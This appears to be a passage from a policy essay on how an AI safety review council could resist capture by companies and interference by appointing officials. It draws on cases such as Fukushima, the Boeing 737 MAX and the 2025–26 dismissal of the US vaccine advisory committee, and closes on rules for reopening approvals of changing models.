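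Penalties on the company are more promising because it has more money. Suppose the company loses its approval if even one bribe comes to light. If the three risks of exposure are independent, the chance of this is 49 per cent, and an additional fine of about $520 million would make bribery unprofitable. But a single investigation might expose all three members or none. The chance of exposure would then be only 20 per cent, and the fine would have to be about $2 billion. Penalties alone cannot protect a decision this valuable, because a company close to bankruptcy couldn't pay that fine, and one that expected to dominate its market might value approval at far more than $500 million.

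The model does not account for conscience. Most people would not sell a vote for slightly more than their expected loss, and some would report the offer. If each of the three members had a 30 per cent chance of reporting it, the company would have only a 34 per cent chance of approaching all three without a complaint. The model also leaves out prison, which deters both the executive who arranges the payment and the member who takes it. Finally, it assumes that a bribed member will vote as agreed, which the company cannot check if the ballot is secret.

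A company under review can look for the council member with large debts, and it can use threats as well as money. *Capture by Threat* (2003), by Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella, analyses interest groups that punish officials who defy them. A threat can cost less than a bribe because the company doesn't have to carry it out if the member complies. The company might hint that a member's university will lose its research funding, or threaten her with a ruinous lawsuit. The council should therefore pay members' legal costs for work they do in good faith.

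### Legal and cheaper forms of influence

A company can openly offer a council member a job. In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the economist Luigi Zingales explains that regulators' skills are specific to one industry, and that many of their best job options are in that industry. If a job were worth an extra $3 million to a member over her career, and a friendly reputation raised her chance of getting it by ten percentage points, the reputation would be worth $300,000 to her, with no risk of prosecution. The prospect of a job can also make a member stricter, since a company may want to hire the person who found faults that everyone else missed. Cooling-off periods delay such moves, but members can still hope for a job afterward.

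A company can also influence the council by choosing what its members see, either by withholding a test result or by sending too much material. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls the second method "information capture". American agencies have to consider everything that companies and others submit, and neither Congress nor the courts make anyone filter it first, so a company is safer sending too much than too little. Wagner (2011) adds that some of the rules behind this were meant to make decisions more open, but they have made many decisions so complicated that only well-informed insiders can follow them.

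A lead member who has 60 hours for a case and reads 30 pages an hour can read about 1,800 pages. If the company submits 18,000 pages and one of them describes a serious failure, she has a 10 per cent chance of reading that page if she picks pages at random. Search software improves her chances if she knows what to look for. The council could limit the main submission to, say, 200 pages, require the company to list its ten most worrying results in it, and treat a serious problem that appears only in an appendix as undisclosed.

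A shared outlook is the least visible influence. Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that money only partly explains why American regulators so often sided with banks before the 2008 crash. People are more likely to accept a view from someone they see as part of their own group, higher in status, or in their social circle. In one experiment he describes, participants in a bargaining game offered more money to people labelled "stars" after an unrelated trivia quiz.

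Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. A company executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, but they worked for the bank's regulator.

AI specialists are probably susceptible to this too, since council members and company researchers may have studied together, co-written papers and admired the same people. But a member may agree with a company's researchers because the researchers are right. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural influence decided the outcome, since people always have several reasons for their beliefs. He later told ProMarket that he thought this kind of capture had become less common.

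### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, so the operators could not keep the reactors cool. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

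The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but NISA did not order any protection and TEPCO did not build it. NISA had also told the power companies that they need not plan for a complete loss of power, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write the report explaining why such planning was unnecessary. NISA failed to answer several requests for evidence of this, so the commission had to use parliament's legal powers to get it.

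Both TEPCO and its regulators had ordinary reasons to avoid strict new rules, even without bribes. New rules could have interrupted the operation of TEPCO's plants and weakened its position in lawsuits, so it opposed them through the power companies' lobbying association. The regulators had told the public for years that nuclear power was safe, and they would have implied otherwise by adopting a strict new rule. NISA also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it lacked the expertise to challenge the companies.

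The commission's findings suggest that a regulator in any country could be captured if it depended on companies for its arguments and on a pro-industry ministry for its budget and staff. This explanation is more useful than the one in the introduction by the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who wrote that the fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and reluctance to question authority. A council can at least refuse to let the party under review draft the reasons for the council's decisions.

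### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in 2017 but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. These "authorized representatives" stayed on Boeing's payroll while acting on the FAA's behalf.

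The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, shows how this failed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to share the result.

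In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. In 2015 another representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. Such concerns stayed inside the company, and Boeing delivered the plane with MCAS relying on one sensor.

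Boeing made MCAS more powerful in March 2016. Hours after two senior managers approved the change, the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who granted the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

The representatives had reason to be cautious. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own specialists, as when they sided with Boeing in a dispute over lightning protection on the 787.

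Other inquiries support the main points, though a report from the opposite party's investigators or from Boeing might have been less critical. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the grounded plane could fly again.

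A regulator has to delegate some of its review to the company's engineers, because they know the product best and no regulator could hire enough people to repeat all their work. But the company should not employ the people who decide what the regulator needs to know.

### What counts as proof of capture

After a disaster, people tend to say that a regulator was captured if it had agreed with the industry. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) compares this with a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a father and son arguing days before the father's murder, the police should question the son, but the argument would not be enough to convict him. Many claims of capture rest on similarly inconclusive evidence, such as an official taking a job with a company a year or so after voting in its favour.

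They define capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should therefore:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

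Suppose a council approves 18 of a company's 20 models. The company benefits, but those 18 may have been safe. To show capture, a critic would need to find approvals that went against the evidence and connect them to something the company did.

The Japanese case comes close to meeting this standard. The public needed protection against a loss of power, the regulators repeatedly postponed or weakened the rules, and the companies lobbied for that result. It is hardest to prove that the lobbying caused the regulators' choices, since an agency inside a pro-nuclear ministry might have made the same ones without it.

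The evidence about the 737 MAX is more mixed. Boeing's own records make clear that it meant to avoid scrutiny, but FAA officials who never learned of the redesign were uninformed rather than captured. FAA managers' decisions to overrule their specialists are better evidence of capture, although the managers may have sincerely disagreed.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases because intent is hard to prove. It also excludes much of what Kwak describes, since companies may influence regulators' outlook without planning to. The standard suits an accusation that could end someone's career, but a council that only wants to correct its own drift can act on less evidence. If it keeps favouring one company without good reason, it should find out why, whether or not anyone intended it.

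Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They think weak capture is probably common and strong capture much less so. A council that is too lenient with large companies but still stops the most dangerous systems needs repair, but closing it would make matters worse.

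### Which defences work

Random assignment makes it harder to know whom to bribe. Suppose the council has a pool of 30 members and draws nine for each case. A company would have to bribe 15 people before the draw to have about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least three of them onto the panel. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one would be caught is 96 per cent. The protection weakens once the company learns who is on the panel, so the council should draw the panel late and decide soon afterwards.

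The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made all these changes together, it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone.

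Rotation stops a company from building a relationship with one reviewer over many years. Klaus Abbink tested it in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), using a laboratory game in which some players could bribe others acting as officials. Bribes were smaller and harmful decisions rarer when players changed partners each round. But the officials in the game needed no expertise, whereas a reviewer who moves on every year may never understand a company's systems well enough to challenge it. The Japanese commission blamed capture partly on regulators' lack of expertise. The council could rotate one of its two lead members at a time, so that someone always remembers the previous case.

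A second independent panel forces a company to corrupt two groups. In the bribery example, the price rises only from $3 million to $6 million, but the chance that at least one bribed member is exposed rises from 49 to 74 per cent. A second panel can also catch honest mistakes. Japan had a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, to check NISA's work, but according to the National Diet of Japan, it went along with TEPCO's inaction too. Different members are therefore not enough if both panels have the same sources and the same outlook. Because a second panel is expensive, a council might use one for its most dangerous cases and for a few others chosen at random.

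The council can assign one member to argue against approval in each case. This is meant to counter a shared outlook by letting someone object without seeming disloyal. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that devil's advocates generally improved decisions compared with advice from an expert alone. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) that a person who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than one playing a part. The council should therefore give the job to a member who already has doubts, if there is one, and otherwise rotate it among members. The critic needs extra paid time and a written reply from the lead members, or the exercise will soon become a formality.

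Bribery is most vulnerable to the risk of exposure, which protected reporting channels can raise. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the American healthcare frauds in the study, compared with 14 per cent of the frauds in other industries. Healthcare whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, which probably explains much of the difference.

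The reports also have to reach someone outside the organisation. Boeing's representatives raised concerns with colleagues who had a schedule to meet, and in a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report problems. A council's members and staff should be able to report an approach to an independent inspector without going through the chair. A reward for evidence of a bribe would follow Tirole's logic, but the inspector should pay only for evidence that holds up, since a rival company might pay someone to make a false accusation.

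Audits of past opinions compare what the council predicted with what happened. There is good evidence that checking affects behaviour. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes an experiment with road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Missing spending was roughly 28 per cent when officials faced a 4 per cent chance of an audit, and about eight percentage points lower when they knew an audit was certain. This was a useful reduction, but most of the losses remained.

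A road is much easier to audit than a judgement about risk. An engineer can dig up the road and measure the gravel, but a dangerous AI system may cause no accident for years, and nobody will see whether a system the council blocked would have been safe. An auditor would also have few cases to work with. If an unbiased council would approve half of all systems and a captured one approves 60 per cent, the auditor would need about 200 cases to have a good chance of noticing. At 12 cases a year, that would take more than 16 years.

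Auditors should therefore check specific predictions as well as approval rates. If the council writes in an opinion that a monitoring system will catch at least 95 per cent of attacks, someone can test that within months. Auditors should also give outside experts a few old files, with the company's name removed, and compare their conclusions with the council's. If the experts are repeatedly stricter than the council about one company's systems but agree with it about everyone else's, the council has a specific problem to investigate, long before it could be seen in the approval rates.

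## Control by the officials who appoint the council

The official who appoints the council can often get a favourable vote by choosing different members, while a company has to win over members it did not choose. The official doesn't need to bribe anyone or break the law, and may sincerely believe that the old members gave bad advice.

Suppose a nine-member council opposes the release of an AI model by five votes to four, and the minister who appoints it wants the model released. He has several ways to change the outcome:

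| What the minister does | Result |
|---|---|
| Dismisses one opponent and appoints a supporter | 5–4 for release |
| Leaves two opponents' seats empty when their terms end | 4–3 for release |
| Adds a qualification that two opponents lack, then fills their seats with supporters | 6–3 for release |
| Cancels the meeting | No opinion |
| Asks other advisers instead | Whatever the people he picked think |

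An empty seat attracts much less attention than a dismissal, because the minister can say he is still looking for the right person. If the charter requires six members for a meeting, he can stop the council's work by leaving four seats empty. The recent history of the American vaccine committee includes almost every method in the table.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

Since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on who should get which vaccines. Once the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, private insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient. Benefits for veterans and people on low incomes also depend on the committee's recommendations. Murphy, the federal judge who heard a lawsuit from medical organisations, gives the fullest account of what happened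 to the committee in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

On 27 May 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. He did not consult the committee. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 of its members.

Kennedy called the committee a "rubber stamp" (Robinson 2026, *Judge Temporarily Blocks RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Policy, Panel Overhaul*) and said that conflicts of interest had long compromised it. He had some evidence of conflicts, but it was old. In 2009 the health department's inspector general reported that 97 per cent of the disclosure forms from the CDC's outside advisers had omissions, and that 64 per cent of the advisers had possible conflicts the agency had failed to identify or resolve. Those forms dated from 2007 and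 covered all the CDC's committees. A 2025 study by Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of vaccine committee members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Even a current conflict would be a reason to remove only the member who had it, and Kennedy removed all 17 members.

The department also gave a more political reason. The previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of whom took their seats in 2024, so the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

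Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissals and added more in September and January. He also removed medical societies, which he called special interest groups, from the working groups that study the evidence before the committee votes. The new committee voted in June 2025 against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. In September it voted to replace the routine recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines with one that left the choice to patients and their doctors. In December it voted eight to three to stop recommending that all newborns receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and to leave the decision to parents when the mother tests negative for the virus. The CDC put all three changes into effect.

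The government then bypassed even this committee. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11. He acted on the advice of the heads of three other health agencies, after the president had asked for a schedule closer to those of other rich countries. Kennedy had chosen every member of the committee by then, so O'Neill had little reason to expect opposition from it and may have bypassed it simply to save time.

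### What American law means by balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to most groups of outsiders that advise the US government. Each committee must have a public charter, which the government must renew every two years, and must generally hold open meetings. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view and for the work the committee does. Officials must also prevent improper influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members.

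The Act does not define a fair balance. For an AI council, it could mean equal numbers of people who expect great danger and people who expect little, or a range of skills with no particular range of opinion. Courts have therefore disagreed about whether they can enforce the requirement. In 1989 three appeal judges in Washington heard a complaint that a food safety committee had no consumer advocates, and one of them thought the question was unsuitable for any court to decide. In 2008 a federal appeals court in California refused to decide whether trade committees needed a public health representative, because it saw no standard it could apply. But in 2020 the appeals court in Boston held that judges can review whether a balance is fair, while accepting that officials can strike many different balances.

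The lawsuit over the vaccine committee was in Massachusetts, where the Boston court's view is binding. The plaintiffs could sue because the committee's work directly affects doctors and patients.

A council with binding powers may fall outside the Act. In Murphy's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the judge asked both sides about a 2025 Supreme Court decision on another health panel, the Preventive Services Task Force. The Supreme Court had said the task force stopped being an advisory committee when Congress made its recommendations binding. The plaintiffs replied that the vaccine committee "remains a primarily advisory body", according to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), and both sides agreed that the Act applied. Still, a founder who wants a binding AI council in the United States cannot count on the Act to keep it balanced, so the law that creates the council would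 need its own balance rule.

### Why the judge blocked 13 members

On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members, all of their committee's votes, and O'Neill's new schedule for children. In this preliminary ruling, he found that the plaintiffs would probably win and that waiting for a full trial would cause harm.

Murphy began with the committee's purpose. Its charter called for people who knew about immunisation and public health, had used vaccines in practice, had done research on them or could assess their safety and effectiveness. He found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the 15 members in March had meaningful experience with vaccines. Two of those six were new appointees whom nobody had yet challenged and whose qualifications he assumed, so only four of the other 13 had such experience.

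Murphy found no sign of relevant expertise in six members, including a psychiatrist, a children's heart specialist and an emergency doctor. He judged that three others had some relevant experience but not enough. One of these three was a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both in 2025. Murphy accepted that many of the nine were experts in their own fields, but wrote that a committee of people from outside the relevant field cannot represent the range of opinion within it.

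The selection process also counted against the government. Choosing members had usually taken about two years, during which the CDC invited applications widely, collected letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and had a steering committee review the candidates. Kennedy named the first new members less than four months after taking office. The department had published no call for nominations, and it gave no reason for abandoning its own procedure.

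Some of Murphy's judgements about individuals are open to question. He did not count an epidemiologist with 115 publications and two decades of research on infectious diseases, because nothing in the record connected her work to vaccines. A vaccine committee needs people who can tell a good epidemiological study from a bad one, whatever the study is about. But the government had given him little more than the short biographies on the committee's website, and counting her would have raised the total only from six to seven out of 15.

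The ruling on O'Neill's schedule had a stronger legal basis. Several laws name the committee in defining which vaccines insurers must cover or the government must buy. Murphy reasoned that these references would be pointless if the CDC could change the schedule without the committee. The government argued that courts could not review its general power to advise the states on health. In reply to a question from Murphy, its lawyer said this would be true even if the secretary recommended a shot that gave people measles.

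Murphy's ruling stopped the unbalanced committee but did not give the 17 dismissed members their seats back. He also rejected the plaintiffs' request to ban meetings and the government's preferred remedy of removing only enough members to restore the balance. He thought that picking out individuals would amount to choosing the committee himself, which was the department's job, so the ruling could not produce a balanced committee.

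### The appeal and the new charters

The government appealed only the block on the 13 members, so the old schedule stayed in force and the committee's votes stayed suspended. In its *Defendants Motion for Oral Arguments* (2026), the government argued that the secretary should be free to rebuild his committee and that courts could review the committee's later actions. Otherwise, it argued, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general would supervise federal appointments.

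At the hearing on 6 October, some of the three appeal judges seemed to have doubts about Murphy's order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why the law authorised or justified blocking the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). He also found it hard to tell which harm the order was meant to prevent. Murphy had written that an unbalanced committee would probably hold more votes with legal consequences, but had also called the question of harm close. Barron's remarks concerned the remedy, so the appeals court could overturn the order on that ground and still leave judges free to decide whether a committee is balanced.

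The appeal still seemed undecided in November. By then the government had changed the text Murphy had used to assess the members. *Doing what we have to do* (Jaffe, 2026) describes a charter from April that widened the list of relevant expertise to include medicine, toxicology, children's neurological development and data science. Jaffe, a lawyer who filed a motion to suspend Murphy's order, welcomed the change. Some of the additions are sensible, since data scientists can help detect rare side effects. But if "medicine" is enough, almost any doctor qualifies, including most of those Murphy had found unqualified.

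Another charter, issued in June, narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways of preventing disease, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the plaintiffs, publishes IDSA Reporter.

Murphy relied heavily on the department's own documents because the Act itself contains so little detail. An official who breaks his own written rules therefore runs a much greater legal risk than one who rewrites them before making the appointments.

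### The cost of a committee that cannot meet

The committee did not meet in the months after the ruling. The CDC had cancelled two meetings by early October, and Raymond expected it to cancel a third. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, gives the example of a new flu vaccine that had done well in tests on older adults. The FDA had approved it, but the CDC had not told doctors how to use it. The COVID-19 vaccines for the 2026–27 season also lacked the committee's usual recommendation, as McCrear and Goad (2026) explain in *Who Recommends COVID-19 Vaccines Without ACIP?*

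Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, listed other unanswered questions at a conference that autumn. They included whether babies should get an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak, and whether people over 75 need a second vaccination against the respiratory virus RSV.

The Cancer Letter's *Cancer vaccine policy in limbo as CDC keeps canceling advisory meetings* (2026) reports that medical societies had been trying for more than a year to fill the committee's role by publishing their own recommendations, including on vaccines that prevent cancer. Doctors can follow this advice, but it does not oblige insurers to pay. Jason Goldman, the immediate past president of the American College of Physicians, another plaintiff, called the societies' effort a "Band-Aid" and said they lacked the resources to replace the committee.

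Both sides bear some responsibility for the gap. The plaintiffs asked for an order that was bound to leave the committee with too few members, at least temporarily. The government says it could not fill the seats because a court might block the new members too. But Murphy had expressly left the department free to appoint a lawful committee, and a normal search begun in March might have produced one before the winter. Instead, the department was accepting nominations until 31 December 2026. An official who distrusts the advice a committee usually gives may see little harm in it giving no advice.

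### A conflict rule that kept out academics

Changing the qualifications for membership can give officials as much control over a council as dismissing members, and it looks more respectable. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who then led the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone with an EPA research grant from its advisory committees. He said members of three committees had received $77 million in such grants over three years.

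A scientist whose laboratory depends on EPA grants may hesitate to criticise the agency, but Pruitt's rule covered only that conflict of interest. It exempted people who worked for state, local and tribal governments, and it added no similar ban for people whose income came from the companies the EPA regulates. The rule mainly affected university scientists, many of whom had won their grants in open competition. Federal guidance had said since 2004 that such grants generally did not threaten a scientist's independence. Some members gave up their seats to keep their funding.

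In April 2020 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because the EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier position. By then the rule had shaped appointments for two and a half years, and the ruling could not undo the advice the altered committees had already given.

Any new conflict-of-interest rule should treat similar ties alike. A rule that excludes researchers with government grants should also exclude those with comparable grants from industry, and an AI council that bars anyone funded by a developer should also ask about money from groups that campaign against developers. The rule should apply only to future appointments unless an independent body finds that a current member's conflict is serious. Officials would then gain much less by inventing a rule to remove particular members.

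### Cutting the reactor committee to its legal minimum

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reduce the staff and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum required by law. The order also directed the committee to focus its licensing reviews on issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy", and it set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

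There is a reasonable case for the order. Delaying safe reactors has drawbacks, and the committee had managed with far fewer meetings in its second NuScale review.

But somebody has to decide what counts as novel, and problems are easy to miss in parts of a design that look familiar. Boron dilution was already a known hazard in older reactors, yet NuScale's own engineers partly missed it. A committee with fewer staff and a narrower brief would be less likely to find similar problems.

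The law gave the committee partial protection. Congress had required it to exist and to review certain applications, so the president could not abolish it by order. But the law did not set the number of analysts or how thorough the reviews had to be. If a charter guarantees only that a council exists, an official can reduce it to a few people who sign letters.

### Why officials may need to replace their advisers

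A newly elected government usually inherits advisers chosen by the previous one. If those advisers can block its policies and it cannot replace them, the election has changed less than voters expected. The argument for letting the government replace them is strongest on questions of acceptable risk, where experts have no special authority.

Experts can also entrench themselves, especially if they choose their own successors. After 20 years, a whole council may share a mistaken assumption that no member notices. A departing government can entrench its own appointees faster by filling every seat in its last year, so the health department's complaint about 2028 had some merit. If the 17 four-year terms had been evenly spread, a new administration could have appointed a majority in a little over two years.

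Replacing every member is sometimes right, and any rule that protects honest members from a bad minister will also make it harder for a good minister to remove captured members. After the Fukushima accident, Japan abolished its nuclear safety agency in 2012 and created a new regulator. Strict tenure rules would have protected the people who had failed to act on the tsunami risk.

Democrats have used the power to dismiss similarly. In March 2021 the EPA's new head, Michael Regan, removed more than 40 members of two scientific panels, many of whom had joined under Pruitt's rule or under his successor. Regan said he wanted to restore the panels' independence. Two of the dismissed members sued, arguing that the new panels included nobody from industry, but a judge declined to suspend the panels.

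Regan ran a public call for nominations before he filled the seats, whereas Kennedy named new members in two days. This difference matters, but a good appointment procedure solves only part of the problem. If every new government replaces the whole panel, members will learn that their seats depend on the next election, and the public will reasonably treat their advice as the governing party's.

The argument from elections is weaker when a council only advises. Kennedy could have kept the committee and had the CDC's director reject its recommendations and publish the reasons. He would then have had to defend his policy against the experts' advice, which an elected government should be able to do. Instead, he replaced the members and got the same policy with what looked like expert support.

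The argument is much stronger when the council's decisions are binding, because an official who cannot reject a decision may have no remedy except to replace the council's members. American constitutional law also supports it. The Supreme Court upheld the Preventive Services Task Force in 2025 largely because the health secretary could dismiss its members and review their recommendations before they took effect. An American council with binding powers and complete protection from dismissal might therefore be unconstitutional. A council could still have fixed terms and narrow grounds for removal if a senior official could openly overrule it.

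### Protecting the seats, the meetings and the money

Fixed qualifications are the easiest defence to write. They should apply to particular seats, such as one for biosecurity and one for statistics, because a general demand for "relevant expertise" lets an official fill every seat from one friendly field. They should be in a statute or a contract that the appointing official cannot rewrite alone, or the official will rewrite them, as the health department did with the vaccine committee's charter.

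Even good qualification requirements mainly keep out unqualified people, so a minister can still choose qualified people who agree with him. If 1,000 people meet the requirements and only 3 per cent share his unusual views, he has 30 candidates for nine seats. Kennedy might have won in court if he had spent a few months looking for vaccine specialists who agreed with him.

Dividing the appointments among several institutions would prevent this more effectively. If three institutions each fill three seats and can remove only their own appointees, one hostile minister controls only three of the nine votes. If he leaves all three seats empty, the other six members can still meet, provided the charter sets the quorum at six or fewer.

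Requiring two institutions to agree on every appointment is a mistake, because either can then keep a seat empty. The president nominates and the Senate confirms members of the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. From January 2017 to March 2022, the board had too few members to decide cases, and more than 3,500 piled up.

The charter could provide for automatic succession, so that a seat left empty for 60 days goes to the next qualified person on a ranked reserve list. It could also fill any seat vacated by a dismissal from that list immediately. A minister who dismissed all nine members would then get nine replacements he had not chosen, so he would have little reason to dismiss them. This would have changed the vaccine case more than any rule about qualifications.

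An independent committee should prepare the list of candidates and renew it every year or two. The US Constitution limits who may appoint officials with significant authority, which would include the members of a council with binding powers. Congress could probably still require a department head to choose from a short list by a deadline.

Letting members stay until their successors arrive is simpler and keeps the council working. But it gives a minister who likes the current members a reason never to replace them, and the members know the minister can end their extra time whenever he or she wants. A limit of six months would reduce both problems.

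The council needs a protected budget because even with every seat filled, it can do very little without staff. The rolling five-year commitment and the industry levy, suggested as protection against companies, would also protect the council from ministers, as long as the money bypasses the minister's department. The charter should also set a minimum number of analysts, because a minister who cannot cut the budget may still be able to reassign the staff.

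Officials can stop even a well-funded council from working by preventing it from meeting. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires balanced membership, but it also requires a government officer to call or approve every meeting and, generally, to approve the agenda. A new council's charter should set a minimum number of meetings a year and allow any three members to call additional ones.

None of these measures prevents a minister from ignoring the council and asking someone else. Congress prevented this in the vaccine case by making insurance coverage depend on the committee's recommendations, and the government did not appeal that part of Murphy's ruling. An AI law could similarly bar companies from releasing certain models until the council has published an opinion, even if the opinion is only advisory.

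If releases must wait for the council's recommendation, a minister who can keep the council from meeting could delay every release, as new vaccines have been delayed while waiting for a recommendation. The law should name a substitute in advance, such as a temporary panel chosen by the national science academy, to take over if the council issues nothing for 90 days. The minister should have no say in who sits on the substitute body.

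## Changing the council's rules and reopening its decisions

An AI company may change a system soon after the council examines and approves it, so the council may need to reopen its decision. The council's rules also become outdated, because the people who write them cannot foresee every kind of system or every form of pressure on members. Reopening a decision should be fairly easy if new facts appear, but changing the rules should be harder because it affects every later decision, not just one product.

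### Conditions and expiry dates

A conditional approval lets a company go ahead if it meets a specific requirement, such as finishing a study or limiting who can use the model. The reactor committee came close to giving one when it supported NuScale's design but asked to see a recovery plan before anyone received a licence to build.

A condition attached to an approval needs an early deadline and a penalty. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, it required the maker, Biogen, to run another trial but gave it until 2030 to report the results. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the trial. If the drug had sold well, patients could have taken it for almost nine years before anyone knew whether it helped them. A better condition for an AI model would be that, by 1 June, employees must be checking 90 per cent of the monitoring system's warnings within a day, or the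 model loses its internet access.

An expiry date makes the company show again that its system is safe enough, even if nobody has complained. One year seems reasonable for a frontier model. If the council approves ten models a year and each stays in use for two years, the council would have about ten renewals a year. If a renewal takes a third as long as a first review, each member would work about 80 hours a year on renewals, on top of the 280 hours estimated earlier.

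A minister could also misuse expiry dates by keeping the council from meeting until approvals expire. This would take every model off the market, including those that hospitals rely on. The charter could therefore extend an approval once, by 60 days, if the company applied for renewal on time and no serious incident remains unexplained.

### What should reopen a case

A case should reopen early if someone discovers a dangerous new capability, a serious incident occurs, or the company weakens a safeguard. Users can give an unchanged model a new capability by connecting it to a new tool, and a company can weaken a safeguard without changing any software, for example by halving the team that reads the warnings.

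Any three council members, the company or an outside tester should be able to ask the council to reopen a decision, but only if they present evidence it has not considered. The arrival of a new member should not be grounds for reopening, because a decision that passed by five votes to four could then be reversed whenever one member was replaced, and no company could plan around an approval. The company should be able to use the same procedure to remove a condition that has proved useless.

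When the council reopens an approval, it should vote again on whether to approve the system, rather than on whether to withdraw approval. Suppose approval takes seven votes out of nine. If withdrawal also took seven, three members could keep a system on the market after a serious accident, even though it could no longer win approval. With a new approval vote, the company would again need seven votes. If approval fails, the council can give customers time to switch to something else, unless the danger is immediate.

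### A rule for a model that keeps changing

The council must first record exactly what it approved. The record should include a cryptographic hash of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, because a version number alone is not enough to identify a model. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra changed completely when OpenAI supplied a new version under the same name. The record should also list the model's standing instructions, filters, tools, permitted users and test scores, because the same files can be much more dangerous with fewer filters or more tools.

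The council could then sort later changes like this:

| Change | The company | The council |
|---|---|---|
| Faster servers or a new screen layout | Logs it | Checks a sample every three months |
| More training, with every danger score less than five points above the approved version's | Submits the new version and its scores ten working days before release | Analysts repeat the most important tests |
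| A danger score five or more points higher, a new tool or a weaker filter | Waits for permission | Two lead members decide, or refer the case to the full council |
| A serious incident | Reports it within 24 hours | The chair and a lead member can suspend the model for 14 days while the full council meets |
| Publishing the model for anyone to download | Makes a new submission | Full review |

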